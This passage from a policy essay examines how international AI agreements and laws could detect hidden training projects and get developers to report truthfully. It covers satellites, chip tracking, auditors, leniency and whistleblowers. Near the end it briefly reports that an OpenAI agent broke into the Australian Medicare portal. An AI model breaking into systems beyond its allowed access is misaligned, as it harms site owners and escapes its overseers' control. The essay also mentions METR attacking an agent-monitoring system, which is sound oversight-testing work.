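An agreement that lets each side resume racing when the other cheats depends on somebody noticing the cheating. Koonin doubts that anybody could, and ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect work on them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three to detect, because making them takes large plants and materials that inspectors can count and sample. Biological weapons are harder to detect because a laboratory can be small, but DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government that plans to release a germ may vaccinate its own population first, which outsiders might notice. Koonin considers AI the hardest to detect, because a data centre that trains a language model differs from one that forecasts the weather "only in degree, not in kind", and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

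Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a rented cloud cluster. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold and about a sixteenth of California's, so neither threshold would give the developer a reason to hide it. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $7 million, so the developer would need more than the "credit card and a cloud account" that Koonin says would suffice.

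He is on firmer ground about what happens inside a data centre than about whether outsiders can find one.

### Which projects are large enough to see?

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that as of November, the three largest sites could supply their computing equipment with about 1,037 MW (Anthropic-Amazon at New Carlisle), 946 MW (Colossus 2) and 824 MW (OpenAI's Stargate at Abilene).

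According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably pick out data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), or 10 MW. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At a site a tenth that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

The table combines their findings with training speeds from an example in which the European Commission assumed that an H100 achieves half its top speed.

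| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power, if the chips are H100s | Can outsiders see it? | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it is difficult to hide | 2 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless somebody hides it | 23 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Seldom | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever | 6 years | 64 years |

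A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore reach the EU's threshold in eight months, but would need six years to reach California's. The lower a treaty sets its threshold, the better its detection has to be. One proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 and are too few for any satellite to find.

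The 10 MW limit comes from a single open-source study that used a computer program to examine satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the study. If a state seriously tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

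### Hidden work in a known building

A company can report a false test score, or not declare a model it uses internally, without building a secret data centre. Satellite images therefore don't help detect the kinds of concealment that critics of licensing mention most.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a verifier must check: that the developer's declarations are true, that its declared work obeys the rules, that it isn't using declared data centres for anything else, and that it has no undeclared ones. A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but find only 10 percent of secret sites, a state that could cheat either way would build a secret site and have a 10 percent chance of being caught.

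A company would find it harder than a state to hide a data centre, because its own government can demand records from the electricity supplier, the builders and the tax office. Companies are therefore more likely to hide AI work at known sites than to build secret ones, which are mainly a concern with governments.

### Six kinds of check

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that they mostly recommend the same few measures. The main measures differ a good deal in what they would reveal.

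| Check | What it can establish | Ready now? | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns how many chips, and perhaps where | Partly | The size of a country's computing stock |
| Satellite and power data | That a large computing site exists | Yes | Little from satellites, more from electricity records |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Yes | The layout and equipment, and possibly models and methods |
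| Hardware-based checks | What known chips have been computing | Mostly not | Only a pass or fail, if the technology works |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation the staff know about | Yes | Anything else the staff let slip |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the other side's consent | Yes | Potentially far more than whether the country complied |

**Chip records** work best for new chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow nearly every new chip from the factory to its data centre.

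Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million, and smaller companies or unknown owners held the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed US-China agreement, reports a more optimistic estimate. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the agreement, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

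Even 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for 30 sites that are each at the limit of what satellites can reliably see. The estimate is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

A chip can help to prove its location, which its owner's name alone doesn't reveal. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method helps to confirm where declared chips are, but it can't find chips that don't reply.

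**Satellite and power data** are already in everyday use. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then uses building permits and company disclosures to help estimate their size. The method is also used outside the United States, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on Huawei's Horinger site in China.

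An electricity company's records will show a steady load of 10 MW, but a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can produce the same load. A cloud company with more detailed data may be able to tell what its customers are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Koonin's claim that training looks just like weather forecasting is therefore too strong where the cloud company and the customer cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

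**Inspections** need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technical tools that don't exist yet. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off, then check that they stay off. Inspections are therefore a strong check on known sites, but they help with secret sites only when inspectors have other evidence of where to look.

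**Hardware-based checks** would let an inspector confirm what a chip had computed without seeing the developer's secrets. In one design, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and the inspector reruns a few stretches of the training to see whether the results match. The checks would run on computers that both sides had secured, which would output only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried something similar on a small scale, running confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

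Checking a frontier training run this way is not yet possible. Ansari notes that the security features in current AI chips don't yet work across many chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Introducing Plan A* expects technology for monitoring data centres to be ready within one or two years. The two estimates may be compatible, because Baker and colleagues say that external sensors could be added to existing chips, though they warn that these would be less precise and that millions might be needed.

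Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware for the same US-China proposal would initially cost less than $10 billion. That is a lot for an inspectorate, but only 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

**Staff** are a promising source of evidence because large AI projects involve so many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 71 percent with 1,254 people, 25 percent with 287 and only 5 percent with 50.

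The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but a leak does become more likely as more people know about a project. A hidden project would probably employ fewer people than an open one and choose them for their loyalty. AI is also taking over some of the work of AI engineers, so a project may soon need fewer people who could leak its existence. Baker and colleagues expect it would still need some, such as managers and the people who build and maintain the data centres.

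**National intelligence agencies** can look for hidden projects without permission. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could secretly use AI to speed up its own research, and lists the objection that foreign agencies, especially China's, would probably find out. But a state that finds a hidden project through spying may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source.

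### Inspection and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that arms control can fail even when inspectors are able to detect cheating. A state needs to see enough of its rival's weapons programme to be sure the rival is complying, but what it sees could also help it defeat the rival in a war. If an inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals more than the inspected state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one.

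This fits AI well. An inspector who could examine a developer's code and models closely enough to confirm a test score could also learn how to build the model. A rival could copy the method or steal the file that contains the model, and so benefit without having to win a war.

The table of checks suggests a trade-off between finding out what a data centre is doing and protecting its secrets. Satellite images and chip records expose fairly little secret information, but they can't show what the data centre is doing. Inspectors and interviewers can find that out today, but they might also learn valuable secrets. Hardware-based checks are supposed to show how a site is used without exposing its secrets, but they are the least developed. For the next few years, governments would have to accept either weak assurance about how known sites are used or checks that could expose a good deal of secret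 information.

Some of the information is less sensitive than it looks. Baker and colleagues separate records of who owns chips from records of what the chips do, and only the second kind contains a developer's most valuable secrets. The locations of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Rivals that would never allow inspectors to examine a model might therefore accept a treaty limited to the number and location of chips, though such a treaty could not enforce a capability threshold.

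### The odds of being caught

Suppose three independent checks each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a hidden project in any year. The chance that all three miss it in one year is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance of detection is about 27 percent. Over three years, the chance that all nine checks miss it is 0.9^9, or about 39 percent, so the chance of detection rises to about 61 percent.

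Both figures are above the 18 percent at which hiding stopped being profitable for the hypothetical developer with $11.2 billion at stake. But a country worried about a rival can't wait three years. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower needed only a year to catch up with the paused leader, and monitors had to catch about 32 percent of cheats in time, so a 27 percent chance of detection in the first year would not quite be enough.

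Real checks are not independent, because a government that vets its staff carefully will probably also take care over its buildings and purchases. A project that escapes one check is therefore more likely to escape the others. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, with an 18 percent chance of being caught by each check in a year, and half are careful, with a 2 percent chance, so that the average is still 10 percent.

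| Type of project | Caught within one year | Caught within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All alike, 10 percent per check | 27% | 61% |
| Careless, 18 percent per check | 45% | 83% |
| Careful, 2 percent per check | 6% | 17% |
| Half careless and half careful | 25% | 50% |

The overall chance of detection over three years falls from 61 to 50 percent. More importantly, the careful projects, which are probably also the most dangerous, have only a 17 percent chance of being caught in that time, just under the developer's break-even figure. If every check relied on the same clue, such as one set of customs records, three checks would be no better than one, and the chance of detection would be 10 percent a year.

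Dependence between detection methods can also work against a cheater. Baker and colleagues point out that defeating a technical check usually takes extra people, any of whom might talk. So a project that tried to avoid the satellites could become more exposed to whistleblowers. None of these probabilities comes from data on AI projects, because no such data exist.

### A shrinking footprint

The odds of finding a hidden project would also fall over time. Kembery estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls to a tenth in about 28 months. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 by early 2029, which is at the limit of what satellites can reliably see. By mid-2031 it would need 1,000 and look like a supermarket. Each tenfold drop would take about 18 months at the fastest rate in Kembery's range and 43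 months at the slowest. Power use would fall even faster, because newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as AI development needs less computing, the search for hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to fail. Inspectors can still monitor known chips and count new ones, because these checks apply to each chip individually. Their analysis implies that governments should start counting early. If every new chip went straight into a monitored data centre, inspectors would need to search only for chips already in circulation when the agreement began.

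As the resources needed to match today's models fall, a hidden project can match them more easily, but under a licensing system a small one would still fall behind licensed developers that kept expanding. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under a pause, the leading developers would stop advancing, and a small hidden project would become more dangerous every year. Falling requirements are therefore a much more serious problem for a pause than for licensing.

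Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They think verification should cover models at or near the frontier, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

### Two treaties that states broke

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and banned the development and production of germ weapons, but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West got its first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,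 acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This example weakens the case for relying on staff alone to expose a hidden project. An enormous workforce kept the main secret for 14 years after the treaty took effect, in a country where talking was extremely dangerous. But a member of staff did eventually reveal it, even though no system existed to protect or reward him.

The case also offers some evidence on whether suspicion starts a race. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and did not start making them again when it later suspected the Soviet Union of doing so. Biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by holding back. A country that held back on AI would lose far more, because AI is useful for almost everything. Suspicion does seem to have helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later wrote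 that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might have corrected that belief much earlier.

Iraq broke a treaty that did have inspections, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the IAEA regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors missed this because routine safeguards covered only declared material. Baker and colleagues distinguish in the same way between checking a declaration and looking for what it leaves out.

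After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and they found and dismantled its secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules that gives inspectors more information and access to places a country has not declared. Countries can choose whether to accept the Protocol, a choice Iraq did not have about its inspections after the war. The United States or China would be much better able to refuse inspections than Iraq was.

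International inspectors can also act on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations this way. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such tips too, so governments with their own interests would have some influence over where it looked.

Work with uranium leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can find on surfaces long afterwards, but Koonin is right that computing leaves nothing comparable. An AI inspector who reached a suspect site late might still find the chips and the cooling equipment, but perhaps no record of what the chips had done.

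### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" at keeping the best chips from spreading, although smugglers have moved some through third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

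Two years into the controls, outside researchers could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten. The top of their range would have been enough chips for a data centre larger than any that existed in 2024.

Some smugglers have been caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, or about 4 percent of the central estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Counting other prosecutions would raise that share. But even when investigators find the seller, the chips may already be running somewhere they can't reach.

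Smuggling on this scale would not necessarily support a competitive secret project. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open ones. Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in September 2024, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then, it is now more than a million. Even if one organisation had collected all 140,000 chips, they would be a large part of a frontier project in 2024 but a small part of one today. They would still be more than enough to exceed the EU's threshold.

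Export controls are also a harder test than a treaty would be in one respect, because China never agreed to them and has no duty to stop smuggled chips. Under a treaty, it would have promised to register every chip, and its customs officers, electricity companies and data-centre operators would be legally bound to help. If the Chinese government kept that promise, private smugglers would have far fewer places to use the chips. But if the government was running the secret project itself, the same officials and companies would be helping to hide it, and other countries would have to rely on their satellites and spies.

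## Which rules give developers a reason to report truthfully?

A developer's incentive to hide capabilities depends on how lawmakers write the rule as well as on how hard inspectors look. A developer expects to gain from hiding when B > p(F + L), where B is the benefit of hiding, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and L is the other losses if caught. A rule can reduce B or raise p, F or L.

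### Duties that apply whatever the score

A law can lower B by giving a developer the same duties whether its model scores high or low. The most detailed US example is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees.

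The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on larger developers. A low test score doesn't exempt a developer from any of these duties. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed verifier to assess it at least every six months.

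The tiers also make the burden more gradual. A company that keeps its three-year spending at $9.9 billion avoids the verifier but not the yearly audit, so it gains less than it would if a single threshold triggered every duty. Each tier still has a threshold, and the behaviour of French employers and Japanese carmakers suggests that some companies will stay just below it. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers need less computing power every year to reach a given ability.

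B would not fall to zero. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that found very dangerous biology capabilities in its model would therefore still have a reason to hide them. But far fewer models would face suspension than would need permission under a licensing law.

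A duty to test raises p, since a missing test is easy to spot. The US House of Representatives bill would require large developers to explain how they check each model for catastrophic abilities. Developers would set their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum standards set by the Commerce Department. A duty to test is only as useful as the tests themselves, and a company can invent the results, as factories in India have done.

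### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

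Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the state regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years while 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
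- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles). The figure from the repeat readings was 59 percent.

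| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent. A switch to better auditors doesn't explain the drop, because many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules.

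About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups of factories and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The dirtiest factories cut pollution, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting raised p for everyone, but it changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the fall in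 pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

This is the best evidence I know of that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report to a regulator. It can't show which part of the reform caused the change, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus mattered on its own. Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Under both the old and new rules, about 30 percent of factories filed no audit.

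An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, but it would have to change the bonus. Gujarat's auditors and checkers measured the same thing with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor was at fault. But two honest AI testers can get very different scores from the same model. If evaluators were paid for matching the repeat test, they would lose money for finding a dangerous ability that the checker had missed. A better bonus would penalise evaluators only for missing what the checker found.

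There are also only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator may need months to learn how one of them works. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year.

### Who would pick the AI evaluator?

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than Gujarat's old rules, but it keeps their central weakness, because the developer still picks and pays the verifier.

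| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Who checks the work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | The Commerce Department, which can order a repeat assessment |
| What does a bad evaluator risk? | Its certificate, in theory | Lower pay in the second year | Its licence |

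The bill gives verifiers some independence. They must send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. They must also state any limits on their access. If a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected, they lose their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers who are held accountable for real outcomes will keep up with the science better than a fixed list of tests.

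Competition could also make auditors more lenient. In Gujarat, auditors competed for factories' business, and a reputation for leniency helped them get it. The bill forbids developers from tying a yearly auditor's payment to the result, and it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the developer to rehire it the next year. There are perhaps five possible clients, so losing one could cost it a fifth of its business.

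The threat of losing a licence counters this only if failures are discovered. A verifier could be too lenient for years before an accident or a second assessment exposed it. Congress could fix much of this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and collect the fees. The bill already has the department charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so paying verifiers from a common fund would be a modest change.

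Anthropic's draft bill has a similar weakness. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relayed a Politico report in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists would have 72 hours to tell the department. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's version "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

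Involving a judge favors honest reporting, because a developer that trusts the process to be fair loses less by reporting a bad result, which makes B smaller. Anthropic has particular reason to want a judge involved, having lost 18 days of sales in June because of a letter it had no chance to contest beforehand. Involving a judge also causes delay, which is a disadvantage if the danger is imminent.

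Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body in July. Industry money would not necessarily corrupt such a body, since Gujarat's central fund would have worked in much the same way if the factories had funded it. But if the largest funders could withhold their share or influence who does the testing, the body would be open to regulatory capture, meaning it would come to serve the companies it was supposed to check.

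Capture is a risk even with public funding, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to. Large developers could also press for standards that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford. If each company that signed the White House accord picks its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor.

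An international inspectorate could choose its own evaluators. The IAEA, for example, selects the inspectors it sends to a country, although the country can reject individuals. This is still a stronger safeguard than letting developers choose their own evaluators, and a state that kept rejecting qualified people would draw attention.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding outside evaluators in a company raises p, especially for the kinds of concealment that satellites can't detect. An evaluator who visits for two weeks sees what the company has prepared, but one who works there for months might hear that an engineer got a higher score with a different harness, or notice that nobody had run the biology test.

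Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to send written questions when it prepared its report on four companies' internal models, and that each question needed an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

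For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When other researchers could join the discussion, they raised many points the group hadn't considered. Cotra's complaint is partly that evaluators can't ask about dangers they haven't thought of, which is a problem even when a company is completely honest.

There is still little evidence about embedded evaluators in AI. METR has tried one embedded assessment, a narrow task in which it attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and Cotra wants to do more of them. No published experiment compares embedded evaluators with visiting ones.

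Other industries have more experience with on-site inspectors. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things their way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long they stay at one site to keep them from growing too close to the staff. American bank supervisors also work inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

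Security is a more serious objection. Every evaluator with deep access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work on company computers and leave their notes behind, and the FRONTIER Act would let them impose such conditions on yearly auditors. But an international agreement might mean Chinese evaluators at Anthropic and American ones at DeepSeek. The US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June, so it probably won't welcome foreign evaluators soon.

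### Lower penalties for owning up

A developer may discover that its own report was false, perhaps because an employee hid a test result. Suppose it would lose $11.2 billion if caught, as in the earlier example, and the regulator has an 18 percent chance of finding out. Staying silent costs the developer about $2 billion on average, while confessing costs the full $11.2 billion if the law doesn't reduce the penalty for developers that confess. The developer would confess only if the regulator cut the penalty by more than 82 percent. In general, the percentage cut has to be larger than the chance that the regulator won't find out.

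With such a large discount, a developer could hide a model, build up a lead, and then confess for a small penalty. The law can prevent this by also making the developer give up what it gained, for instance by withdrawing the model until it has a licence. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can set the penalty for confessing just below the average penalty for staying silent, which leaves deterrence almost unchanged.

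Cartel enforcement has used this idea for decades. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity from prosecution to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation had started. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that leniency raised the detection rate of cartels by 62 percent and lowered their formation rate by 59 percent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so he inferred these effects from the timing of discoveries. Discoveries jumped after the new policy began and then fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

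Leniency gives an AI developer less reason to confess than it gives a cartel member. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first, and only the first gets immunity. A developer that hides its own test score has no partner who could do that. The nearest equivalent is an employee who might report it, so leniency for companies probably works best alongside protection for whistleblowers.

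Aviation offers a different model, aimed at mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, as long as no crime or crash was involved. The scheme has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people report errors when it is safe to do so. But it doesn't protect people who break rules deliberately, so it provides little evidence about developers that lie.

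It would suit AI incidents better than it would suit false test scores. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal without anyone at the company intending it, and the company took at least 29 days to tell the agency that ran the site. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. A 29-day delay would miss that deadline by 26 days and could cost the developer up to $26 million.

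But the bill might not have covered that breach. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a model without defining the term, and it does not clearly include a break-in that harmed nobody. The developer would also report to Washington rather than to the owner of the website. The daily penalty is modest for the largest developers. If hiding something is worth $2 billion, a single violation would have to continue for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before the maximum penalty cancelled the gain.

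The bill doesn't reduce the fine for a developer that admits an earlier report was false. The government would lose little by adding such a reduction. But the developer could still lose customers even if the regulator waived the fine, so it might stay silent unless the regulator kept the admission confidential for a time.

### Staff who report their employer

Protecting whistleblowers makes concealment more likely to be detected in cases where outsiders wouldn't know where to look. Rewarding them may make detection more likely still. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered, and many of those cases involve health care. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health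 care but only 14 percent in other industries.

Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so money can't explain the whole gap. Even so, the gap suggests a reward could make a difference. As an invented example, if a reward raised the chance that any one person reports a violation in a given year from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, and 287 people knew about the violation, the chance that at least one of them reports it would rise from 25 to 76 percent. A developer could respond by telling fewer people. If only 50 knew, the chance would rise from 5 to 22 percent.

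AI companies have sometimes used the threat of financial penalties to discourage staff from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report internally, but it doesn't pay rewards for reporting.

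The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but it has no section protecting employees from retaliation. This omission is strange because the Act's verifiers depend on staff telling them the truth. An employee who tells a verifier about a hidden test result would need as much protection as one who reports it to the government.

Tips can also be wrong, because the person reporting may misunderstand a project, hold a grudge or hope for a reward. An ordinary regulator can investigate quietly, but a false tip about a rival country's secret project could feed an arms race if it leaked before anyone had checked it. An international body would need a way to test such claims quickly. Whistleblower laws also do little to expose a project run by a state that can imprison those who talk.

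### What if everyone shared their research?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, goes much further than any of these bills. Its central device is "total research transparency". As Cotra explains it, everybody can see anything that any AI researcher can see, such as training code, model designs or experimental results, and can run any experiment that any researcher can run. The model weights stay secret, even from the researchers, and so do customers' data.

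Transparency on this scale would greatly raise p for work inside the scheme. A developer would struggle to understate a model's biology score if outsiders could run the test themselves. Researchers at competing companies would also be checking, and they have the skill and motive to catch cheating. Cotra expects that this could allow simpler rules, because outsiders could object to conduct that broke the spirit of a rule even if the rule didn't spell out that case. Competitors may also object to harmless conduct, so a neutral party would still have to judge their complaints.

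It would also lower B. A company that discovered a better training method could not keep it to itself, so it would gain less by racing to find one. For the same reason, companies would hate it. Cotra accepts that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on third-party auditing is more likely, and METR's job is to develop one.

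The scheme would both hinder and help secret projects. A hidden project couldn't question or hire people in the open system without risking exposure, but it could read everything they published. Suppose that open researchers make ten useful discoveries a year and a small secret team makes one. If the open researchers published their work, the secret team could use all eleven discoveries, one more than anyone else, instead of only its own.

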